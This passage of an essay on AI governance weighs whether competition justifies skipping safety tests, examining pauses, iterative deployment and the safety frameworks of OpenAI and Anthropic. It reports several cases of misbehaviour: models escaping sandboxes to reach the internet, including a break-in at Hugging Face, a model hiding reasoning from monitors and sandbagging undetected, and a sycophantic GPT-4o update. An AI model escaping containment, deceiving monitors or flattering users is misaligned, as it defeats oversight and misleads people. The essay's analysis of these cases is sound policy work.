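OpenAI paused again in September. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that it stopped training its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

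Rivals kept releasing models during the pause. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days into it, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the day before it ended, as Reuters and 9to5Google reported. Neither company could have trained a new flagship in so few days, so both would presumably have launched these models anyway. OpenAI also had finished models to sell, so customers would hardly have noticed that training had stopped. Its website lists the release of GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, and it advertised GPT-6.1 Sol as nearly as capable as Astra at a fifth of the price.

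During the 11-day pause, OpenAI had AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training. A board that counts a short delay only as a loss overlooks discoveries like these.

In late September OpenAI also shelved a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model was not good enough at keeping to what users had authorised. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the release of its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. OpenAI claims that the new model beats Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of multistep professional work, at a fraction of the cost. This is the company's account of its own product, but it suggests that OpenAI is still competing after holding back a release.

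The financial evidence is more mixed. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, far above the $852 billion of earlier in the year but below the target of about $1.4 trillion that Reuters reported in late September. OpenAI also postponed its stock-market listing until 2027, so Anthropic listed first. A critic of restraint could point to the lower valuation and the delayed listing, although neither report attributes them to the pauses, and valuations move for many reasons. Anthropic had also held back in August, and its listing still went ahead in November.

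Fortune (2026) reported in July that American export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, entirely for several weeks. Suspending products already launched is worse for a company than launching them late, but by early September Anthropic's next Fable model led Artificial Analysis's ranking.

This evidence is reassuring about short delays, but it can't prove that they do no competitive harm. At 16 points a year, an 11-day pause would set OpenAI back about half a point on Epoch's index, which is too little to detect. A pause in training may also take months to affect the products on sale. There are only a handful of cases, and in many of them the leaders were losing time together. OpenAI and Anthropic held back at roughly the same time in August, and officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 for reasons similar to those behind the suspension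 of Anthropic's models. Companies may also choose to pause when it will hurt them least. And no benchmark measures influence over the industry, which a mission-bound developer says it wants to protect.

Still, the case for skipping a three-week test depends on the company losing a lot by waiting. Its directors would have to explain why three weeks would do so much damage when OpenAI lost so little, as far as anyone can see, from a scrapped flagship and a gap of nearly two months.

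### An earlier case in which waiting was expensive

The best example for the directors is Anthropic's decision in 2022 to use the first version of Claude for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic had trained the model that spring, and *Core Views on AI Safety* explained the decision a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it was a household name by the time Anthropic brought Claude to market in March 2023.

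Anthropic's restraint did not prevent the release of chatbots, and it probably lost the company a large part of the consumer market. The case shows that rivals can fill the gap when one developer holds back. But Anthropic stayed at the technical frontier. By Epoch's measure, its Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024 as the most capable model available. Anthropic had kept training new models while it held back the old one, and a company whose board delays a release to finish a test can also keep training.

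### Releases that hurry other releases

ChatGPT also shows what can happen when a developer doesn't wait. OpenAI, which has a charitable mission, released it, and Google, a larger company, loosened its standards to keep up. Google had already built a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but had kept it from the general public. Within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, *The New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". In January 2023 it reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI, and in February Google announced its own chatbot, Bard.

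OpenAI has also faced competitive pressure. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that rivalled some of OpenAI's best. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", meaning bring them forward.

In both cases, one company's release may have made a rival's more likely. The cases don't show how much sooner the rivals moved, because Google and OpenAI were both already planning new products. Still, given these cases, a board can't safely treat its rivals' timetables as fixed.

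### Experiments with people

Laboratory experiments on competition give some idea of how people behave in a race, although most don't involve AI. In a common design, participants receive money and can spend any part of it on tickets for a prize. Each participant's chance of winning is their share of all the tickets, and nobody gets back what they spent. Roman Sheremeta reviewed 30 such experiments in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (2013). In the median experiment, participants spent 72% more than the equilibrium prediction for players who care only about money. If AI executives behave like these participants, real races may be fiercer than predicted by models that assume rational calculation.

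A second kind of experiment adds the risk of a shared disaster. Milinski and colleagues (2008), in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*, put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept the money they had left. If it fell short, everyone in the group lost all their remaining money with a probability the researchers had announced in advance.

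| Chance of losing everything if the group falls short | Average payoff from giving a fair share, if the group succeeds | Average payoff from giving nothing, if the group fails | Groups that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

People cooperated more when the risk was higher, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's result that firms can sustain restraint when disaster is likely enough. But half the groups failed even when the risk was 90%, although success would have left an average member with five times as much as giving nothing and failing. The students were also playing for small sums, with no shareholders and no way to make an agreement. The experiment supports the worry that people may fail to cooperate even when cooperation would benefit them, but it doesn't show that a particular company's rival will refuse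 to wait.

A role-playing game called Intelligence Rising is closer to the subject but much less controlled. Players act as governments and AI companies over several imagined years. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew on facilitators' experience of 43 games. They describe races as destabilising and report that players made international agreements, some of which proved hard to keep. This roughly fits the theory, but we can't infer from facilitators' impressions how often real companies would cooperate.

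### Calls to slow down together

Many people who build advanced AI have publicly endorsed the view that no company can slow down alone. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports on "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter from employees of the leading developers, including chief executives and chief scientists. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools to control the pace of automated AI development. Nearly half of the signatories at launch worked for Anthropic.

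According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories believe that no single country can slow things down either. They blame "intense competitive pressure", as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic had similarly argued in June that a pause by one developer would change who leads the field without creating the wider deliberation needed. It wanted several well-resourced developers, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other.

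This is useful testimony from people who know the industry well, but many of them work for companies that benefit if the public accepts it. The signatories also ask for ways to slow "frontier-wide progress", which is much bigger than a three-week delay and which nobody supposes one company could do alone. Zvi Mowshowitz endorses the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and reads it as preparation for future coordination, not a call to change the pace now.

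The letter weakens one part of the directors' case. If employees of every leading developer want a way to slow down, rivals are less reckless than proponents of the competitive-necessity argument usually assume. Altman told reporters in July that pacing development was "in everyone's interest", and Axios reports that OpenAI helped shape the letter's wording. If expectations about rivals can determine whether firms race or pace development, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, public statements like these should make each company somewhat more willing to risk holding back.

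Amodei took the idea further in September with the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators without waiting for other companies. ANI reported that Altman agreed the industry needed to pace itself and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. That promise from Anthropic's closest rival is hard to reconcile with the claim that one company's restraint achieves nothing.

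This example has limits. Letting evaluators in is a much smaller concession than giving up a lead, and Altman had only made a promise, which OpenAI still had to keep. The two companies were also competing for sales throughout the autumn. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model. Directors at other companies could cite him as proof that some rivals won't join an agreement. But in his example, Meta held back on its own, for the sort of reason that the board in the three-week case rejected.

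### A rival that had already given up

Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July letter, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project. According to Axios, he warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. The physicist Joseph Rotblat's experience on the project also suggests that work begun in response to a rival can continue after the rival has gone.

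Rotblat, a Pole who had been working in Britain, joined the project at Los Alamos early in 1944. He explained his reasons in a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*. He disliked the idea of an atomic bomb, but feared that German scientists were building one and thought that only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using it. This competitive-necessity argument was respectable, because German scientists had discovered nuclear fission and outsiders knew little about their progress.

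Late in 1944 Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb programme. He felt that his reason for working on the Manhattan Project had disappeared, asked to leave, and sailed for Britain. Almost all his colleagues stayed. He recalled that the most common reason they gave him was scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. By his account, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had said months earlier that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. The project tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

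Some of those later reasons may have been good, but they were different from the one that had persuaded Rotblat to join. By then the project had staff, money and momentum that did not depend on any German bomb. His leaving did not obviously slow it, and directors may take this as support for their view of lone restraint.

Unlike Rotblat, AI developers in 2026 have real rivals close behind them. But a particular threat from a rival can disappear quickly even when the rival remains. Suppose a company had skipped a safety test in September 2026 to get ahead of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI planned to release in October. OpenAI then shelved the model, so the company would have taken the risk to beat a launch that never happened. A board that uses a rival's launch to justify a risk should record which launch it means and how it knows about it, and reconsider if the launch is cancelled.

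## The argument that gradual release makes AI safer

Directors can defend an early release without mentioning rivals by arguing that AI becomes safer because people use it. OpenAI has relied on this iterative-deployment argument since at least 2023.

### How OpenAI has made the case

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023) proposed releasing a series of weaker systems on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), to avoid having only "one shot to get it right". The company argued that a gradual transition would let people find out what AI does well and badly, and let governments regulate it, while the stakes were still fairly low. It said it would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if the balance between the benefits and dangers of release shifted. One of the dangers it listed was speeding up an unsafe race.

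OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, added a theory of how AI progresses. The company had once expected AGI to arrive in a single jump, and thought it could prepare only by treating earlier systems more cautiously than seemed necessary. It now expected a series of steadily more useful systems, and thought it could learn from each one how to make the next one safe. It wrote that, on this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". But it also said that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it might limit the model to trusted users or release only tools the model had built.

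OpenAI's leaders widened the argument in 2026. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) describes a society-wide effort to withstand AI's dangers as an "expansion" of iterative deployment. For example, he wants people to use models that are good at hacking to secure important software quickly. He adds that this is not meant to be OpenAI's only safety strategy. In June, he and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, compared AI with cars, which they say became broadly beneficial only because societies built seatbelts, traffic laws and crash testing around them (Altman and Pachocki, 2026, *Built for broad benefit*). They also think the world is safer if many people hold AI's power than if a few companies or governments do. That may be true, but it supports giving many people access eventually and has little bearing on whether a particular model should be released before its tests are finished.

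### What the argument claims

OpenAI's statements combine three claims, and evidence for one of them may do nothing for the others.

The easiest claim to accept in this argument is that real use reveals failures that tests miss. Hundreds of millions of people will ask a chatbot for things that no tester would think of. The dispute is over how much harm is done by learning this way, and whether the developer could have learned the same thing with less harm.

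OpenAI also claims that society adapts better to small steps. Teachers, for example, saw chatbots write mediocre essays before they saw them write good ones. But small steps help only if people have time to adapt between them. American regulators didn't require seatbelts in new cars until 1968, sixty years after Ford introduced the Model T, while AI companies release new models every few months. OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, is trying to speed up the adaptation. Its *Resilience in the age of AI* reports that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for this sort of work.

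The remaining claim is that early release avoids a sudden jump later. A developer that kept its models secret for three years and then released the newest one would shock people. But releasing models along the way doesn't slow the developer's own progress. It may well speed up progress, because sales pay for research and a launch can provoke rivals, as ChatGPT provoked Google.

The steps may also be too large for this kind of learning. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each changes little. He was not convinced that OpenAI's successive systems would differ so little. Developments in 2026 support his doubt, at least for cyberattacks. In February, OpenAI released the first model it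 treated as having "High" cyber capability, and by 1 September it had one at "Critical", the top level in its framework.

### When learning by release works

Releasing an AI system to learn from its use is sensible when the developer can see the failures, each failure does limited and reversible harm, and the developer could not learn the same thing from a smaller release.

Suppose a new model fails badly in one session out of every 100,000, and people hold 100 million sessions with it a day. A test of 10,000 sessions before release would have only about a 10% chance of triggering the fault, so real use would reveal a problem that the test would probably miss. If engineers then take three days from launch to find the cause and fix it, the number of people who suffer in the meantime depends on how widely the company releases the model.

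| Share of traffic | Sessions a day | Failures on the first day | Failures before the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 million | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1% | 1 million | 10 | 30 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 1 | 3 |

A release to 1% of traffic gives the engineers ten failures to study on the first day, which is plenty, and it spares 2,970 people. The company gains almost nothing by going straight to full release.

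A full release is more useful when failures are hard to see. Suppose users report only one failure in 20, and engineers need five reports to recognise a pattern. About 100 failures will then happen before they find the fault, however large the release. The full release reaches that number in two and a half hours, and the 1% release in ten days. But during the three days of repair that follow, the full release causes another 3,000 failures and the 1% release another 30. With the full release, engineers find the fault about ten days sooner, but users experience nearly 3,000 more failures. That may be acceptable if the failure is a garbled recipe, but not if it is dangerous medical advice.

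These calculations assume that failures are random accidents, but an attacker who finds a way past a model's filters can use it thousands of times and teach it to others. A developer worried about misuse should therefore choose who gets access instead of opening the model to a random 1% of users.

### Why the reasoning fails for a catastrophe

Now suppose a far rarer and worse fault, where the model helps to cause an irreversible catastrophe in one session out of every 10 billion. The company releases the model to 1% of traffic for three days, or 3 million sessions. The chance of a catastrophe in that time is 0.03%, so the directors almost certainly see nothing wrong and release the model to everybody. The chance is then 1% a day, or 63% over 100 days.

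The uneventful trial would have looked the same if the model had been perfectly safe. Three million sessions without a catastrophe show, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is below about one in a million, a limit still 10,000 times the rate in the example. If the catastrophe happens during the trial, the company learns about the fault from the event it needed to prevent. A small release reduces the risk while it stays small, but the directors can't learn from it when it is safe to expand.

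Defenders of iterative deployment can reply that catastrophes usually have smaller precursors. Before anyone brings down a power grid with a model's help, many people will probably have tried and failed, or succeeded against a less important target, and a developer that watches for such attempts can act in time. This is a good reply where the precursors exist and the developer can see them, but they may be getting harder to see. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in the written reasoning that monitors read. When testers told Astra to underperform deliberately, it could do so undetected. OpenAI adds that these results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall.

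The good record of earlier releases is weak evidence here too. OpenAI explained in the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* that its models had so far been safe to deploy, in the areas the framework covered, because they weren't capable enough to do severe harm. Releasing weak models without disaster doesn't show that gradual release will work for strong ones. Altman seems to agree. In November 2026, Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* quoted him as saying it would be "very bad" if companies treated the next four years like the last four.

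Altman also excludes catastrophic risks from the argument. *Thế giới nên chấp nhận những điều tồi tệ của AI*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh, reports him saying in October that the world should accept some bad outcomes, such as fraud and large cyberattacks, in return for AI's benefits, but that he would not accept truly catastrophic risks, including a serious loss of control. In Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*, he calls a 10% chance of human destruction by the end of the decade unacceptable. So Altman, the best-known advocate of iterative deployment, offers little support to directors who skip a safeguard against catastrophe.

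### GPT-2 and the dispute over its history

OpenAI first tried a gradual release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs but then tended to produce nonsense. The company feared malicious uses, so it released four versions, from smallest to largest. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, the smallest came out in February with 124 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, came out in November.

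OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* describes what the company had learned by the end of the staged release. In a survey by researchers at Cornell, people rated the credibility of text from the three larger versions of GPT-2 at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. The last increase was small, which made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

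OpenAI needed a public release only for the finding about misuse. It had given four research organisations access to the full model months before releasing it to the public, so it could have learned much of the rest from a very small release.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and other developers released larger models that autumn. OpenAI still continued its staged release because it wanted to give the field a complete example of one. Directors who abandon a safety plan because a rival has launched a model would be departing from the practice that gave rise to iterative deployment.

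OpenAI's 2025 post attributed its caution over GPT-2 to the old belief that AGI would arrive in one jump. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI and worked on the release, objected that none of the caution had depended on that belief. Nolan reports that he called the release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one. He feared that this account set up a burden of proof under which a company keeps releasing models unless critics have overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

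In April 2026 Altman conceded part of Brundage's point by crediting GPT-2 with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, but he also called the original worry "misplaced" in retrospect. The lack of serious misuse suggests that the worry was exaggerated, though it doesn't show that checking was a mistake. Brundage's fear about the burden of proof matters more for a lawsuit. A plaintiff already has to prove that a release harmed the mission, and this becomes harder if directors may treat every precaution that turned out unnecessary as an error.

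### The update that flattered its users

An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, is the best example of release revealing what tests had missed. OpenAI finished rolling it out on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on Monday, which took about a day. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

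OpenAI had tested the update in several ways, including a trial with a small number of users. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that none of the pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy and that the users in the trial seemed to like the model. This seriously complicates the worked example, in which the small release succeeds because engineers can recognise a failure. Users who enjoyed the flattery would have reported a success, and a larger trial of the same kind would have produced more approval.

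Some of OpenAI's expert testers sensed before launch that the model was slightly off, but the company released it because users in the trial had liked it. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was giving automated tests and the user trial more weight than its experts' judgement. The full release therefore partly confirmed what OpenAI's own staff had already suspected. It also showed how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company could hardly have learned just by testing the model.

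OpenAI responded by adding more checks before launch. It promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when the metrics looked good, and planned an extra trial phase for volunteers in some cases. The harm was mostly of the kind that iterative deployment can tolerate, since the company could restore the old model within days, but this couldn't undo the harm to anyone who had already acted on the model's bad advice.

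### Releasing to a chosen few

Anthropic took a more cautious approach in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding software flaws. The company gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws in it before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that these organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

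Anthropic learned from the restricted release that fixing flaws was now harder than finding them. It had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, who had fixed 75. The average repair took two weeks, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reports down. Laboratory tests of how quickly Mythos Preview finds flaws could not have shown how quickly overworked volunteers repair them. The slow repairs are good evidence for OpenAI's claim that society needs time to adapt, and Anthropic got that evidence without a public release.

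In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found it odd that almost none of the flaws had been patched and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic explained that the usual 90 days for repairs had barely begun and that publishing unpatched flaws would help attackers. Those are reasonable answers, but outsiders still couldn't check the figures, so a developer can learn a great deal from a restricted release while the public has to take the lessons on trust.

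Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in June. The company still held back from a general release because, as far as it knew, no developer, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse.

OpenAI restricted particular uses of GPT-6 Astra instead of the whole model. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed on 7 August that internal tests had raised the possibility of a Critical cyber rating, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. Two days later OpenAI began a broad release but kept the most advanced cyber features for a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) had reported.

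In this case, tests before release had already revealed the most important danger. In tests designed to trick it into helping, Astra also refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Separate filters provided another safeguard. Real use could better show how often these safeguards would obstruct honest work. OpenAI expected them to cause more trouble for legitimate users than it ultimately wanted, and planned to adjust them after launch.

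### Gradual release and the missing safeguard

The argument for iterative deployment is about how quickly and how widely to release a model, so it can justify releasing one in stages. It does not by itself justify releasing a model without a safeguard that the developer has promised, because which protections must be ready first is a separate decision. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, warned in Nolan's article that gradual rollouts may expose the public to dangerous abilities before developers have fully dealt with them. A promise to have safeguards ready first is meant to prevent that.

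The board in the three-week case could have tried to learn from a release to a few trusted security firms, or from a public release with the cyber abilities switched off. Either might still have broken the letter of its rule, but would have been much easier to defend. The board chose a full release instead. It most needed to learn whether the filters worked, and it would have learned that from the outside test without giving real attackers the model.

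The benefits to society were small as well. People were already getting used to the rival's model, so a later release would not have caused a sudden jump. This is a problem for directors who use both defences together, because the closer the rival's model is to their own, the less society gains from getting theirs three weeks early.

The directors' best reply is that safeguards also improve through use. An outside team may spend three weeks attacking a filter, but after release thousands of people will attack it every day, using methods the team never imagined. Only use by real customers can show how often the filter blocks legitimate work. A company that waits for a perfect safeguard could end up never releasing its model. OpenAI reports that it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February 2026.

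This is a strong argument for continuing to improve a safeguard after release, but a poor one for releasing a model before anyone knows whether the safeguard works at all, because developers can practise on a less dangerous model. Anthropic planned to do this with Mythos Preview, saying in a passage quoted by Willison that it would launch new safeguards with a less risky Opus model and refine them there. OpenAI started Astra with strict filters that it could loosen later. Early mistakes under either approach would mostly inconvenience honest users, whereas under the board's approach in the example they would help attackers.

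The argument for gradual release is more convincing when a safeguard cannot be completed without real use. For example, a framework might require a filter that rarely blocks legitimate security work, but laboratories may not have enough realistic requests to measure how often the filter does so. A small release with an overcautious filter would then be a reasonable way to finish developing it. The directors would still need to say in advance what they expected to learn, how they would notice a failure and what would make them withdraw the model.

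According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI proposed in November 2026 that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold.

### Harm before any release

Iterative deployment also can't justify harm that a model causes while its developer is still testing it, because the public can't benefit from using a model or adapt to it before it is released. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over this kind of harm. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, the state accuses the company of developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and relies on the July break-in at Hugging Face.

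Two days later Altman told the DealBook conference that such incidents were lessons, according to *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He added that OpenAI practises iterative deployment and that facing reality is the only known way to make the technology safe. But OpenAI had not released the model behind the Hugging Face break-in, so the incident was not an example of iterative deployment. The company did learn from the incident and built a new test around it, but that does not rule out carelessness as the cause.

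Directors could fairly respond that delaying a release doesn't remove all the danger, because a model can do harm while it is still in-house. That risk is a reason to put safeguards in place earlier. OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards for a model at Astra's level during development as well as before release.

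## Framework clauses that respond to what rivals do

Several developers have written the competitive-necessity argument into their safety frameworks. Their boards may therefore now be able to respond to a rival's launch by releasing a model early, even where this would once have breached the framework.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's clause dates from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. The framework covers capabilities that could lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Models with "High" capability must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" this risk before release, and models with "Critical" capability must also have them during development.

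OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says the company may lower the safeguards it requires of itself in a capability area if another developer releases a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post announcing the change, gives four conditions. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

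Directors can use the clause only after a rival has acted, not merely because they fear what a rival will do next month. The framework also covers systems that a rival has developed but not released, though OpenAI would struggle to confirm rigorously what a competitor keeps in-house.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own leaders, judges whether safeguards are good enough and makes recommendations. Top management accepts or rejects them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI doesn't assign the four conditions to anyone else, so presumably the same people would decide whether the company had met them, and no outsider would have to agree.

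| Condition | What an outsider could check | What stays inside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's release has changed the risk | How the rival's model handles dangerous requests, if it is on sale | How OpenAI weighed the evidence |
| Public acknowledgement | Whether OpenAI made one | Very little |
| No meaningful rise in overall risk | Whatever reasoning OpenAI publishes | The full assessment, and how large a rise it would call meaningful |
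| Safeguards more protective than the rival's | The information OpenAI shares to support the claim | Test results it withholds |

The third condition is the weakest, because OpenAI gives no figure for a meaningful increase. It promises to publish its reasons for major releases but may redact them to protect safety or intellectual property. The fourth is better, since OpenAI must share information to back up its claim. But a company can be more protective than a reckless rival and still be quite reckless. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical response to the 2025 version, says that version "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI generally doesn't state in the sections on safeguards how sure it must be that the safeguards work.

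OpenAI appears never to have invoked the clause. Invoking it properly requires a public acknowledgement, and none is known. In August 2026 the company instead tightened its safeguards, adding monitoring and isolation requirements after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

But the absence of an announcement is weaker evidence than it looks, because rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without one. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it must consider, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments". The four conditions don't apply to this step. If a competitor releases something dangerous, the group could conclude that OpenAI's existing safeguards are now sufficient, and nobody would have to announce that the standard had changed.

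The clause seems to have remained in the framework after the upheaval of that summer. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the company's plans on 18 August. In a post that day, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework to cover training and deployment together, but did not mention the clause. In 2025 the company had said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability, but in August 2026 the update was still only planned, and its Astra model might already have reached that level. No new version seems to have appeared by 18 November, when OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described its safeguards from training to release.

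In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its rules on accepting and reducing risk have no equivalent of the clause. Under those rules, OpenAI does not deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. This difference could matter where the law requires a company to follow its published framework. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, and OpenAI (2026) wrote when introducing the document that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

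### How Anthropic's pause commitment changed

Anthropic's earlier promise to hold back was firmer than its present one, but it always had an exception for rivals. Under the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions substantially, in consultation with governments, in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

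Version 2.0, in October 2024, had a much broader exception. If another developer passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that this would add little risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate. OpenAI's clause, published six months later, looks very similar.

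Outside these exceptions, the rule was strict, and Anthropic summarised it as a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Directors who went ahead without them would have had to show that an exception applied.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed that default in February 2026, for the reasons Anthropic gave about collective action. The policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

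Anthropic's recommendations for all developers can differ greatly from its own plans. For AI that dramatically speeds up research, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even teams backed by the most powerful states could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Its own plans for that threshold include ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development, systematic tests of the model's behaviour and better internal attempts to defeat its filters. Anthropic could do all of this and still be unable to make the argument.

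There is a decent case for promising less. A company that must halt if a model crosses a threshold has a strong incentive to find that the model fell just short. Goals that staff can reach may change their work more than a drastic rule that everybody expects to be waived. Anthropic says its public goals are meant to be a "forcing function" of this sort, and that it will grade itself on them openly. But it says they are not hard commitments, so missing one would not be a breach. A company that grades its own progress can still release the model, which was GovAI's main worry about the change.

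### Appendix A

Anthropic kept some commitments to delay and made them depend on what its competitors do. Appendix A of version 3.0 sets out three situations, two of which concern "highly capable" models. The February policy provisionally defined these as models that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one.

| Situation | Evidence needed | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
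| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and leads the field | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To delay until it matches or exceeds their overall risk reduction |
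| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard | Strong evidence that it has one, and that Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table has a large gap. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are a few months apart, and only one of the competitors is careless. The first row doesn't apply because Anthropic lacks a clear lead, and the second doesn't apply because of the careless competitor. The third row might still apply, but it doesn't require a delay. Appendix A therefore leaves Anthropic free to proceed in exactly the kind of market that the competitive-necessity argument is about.

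Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the market is close to this. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei estimates the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If a few months counts as "soon", the first row would rarely apply.

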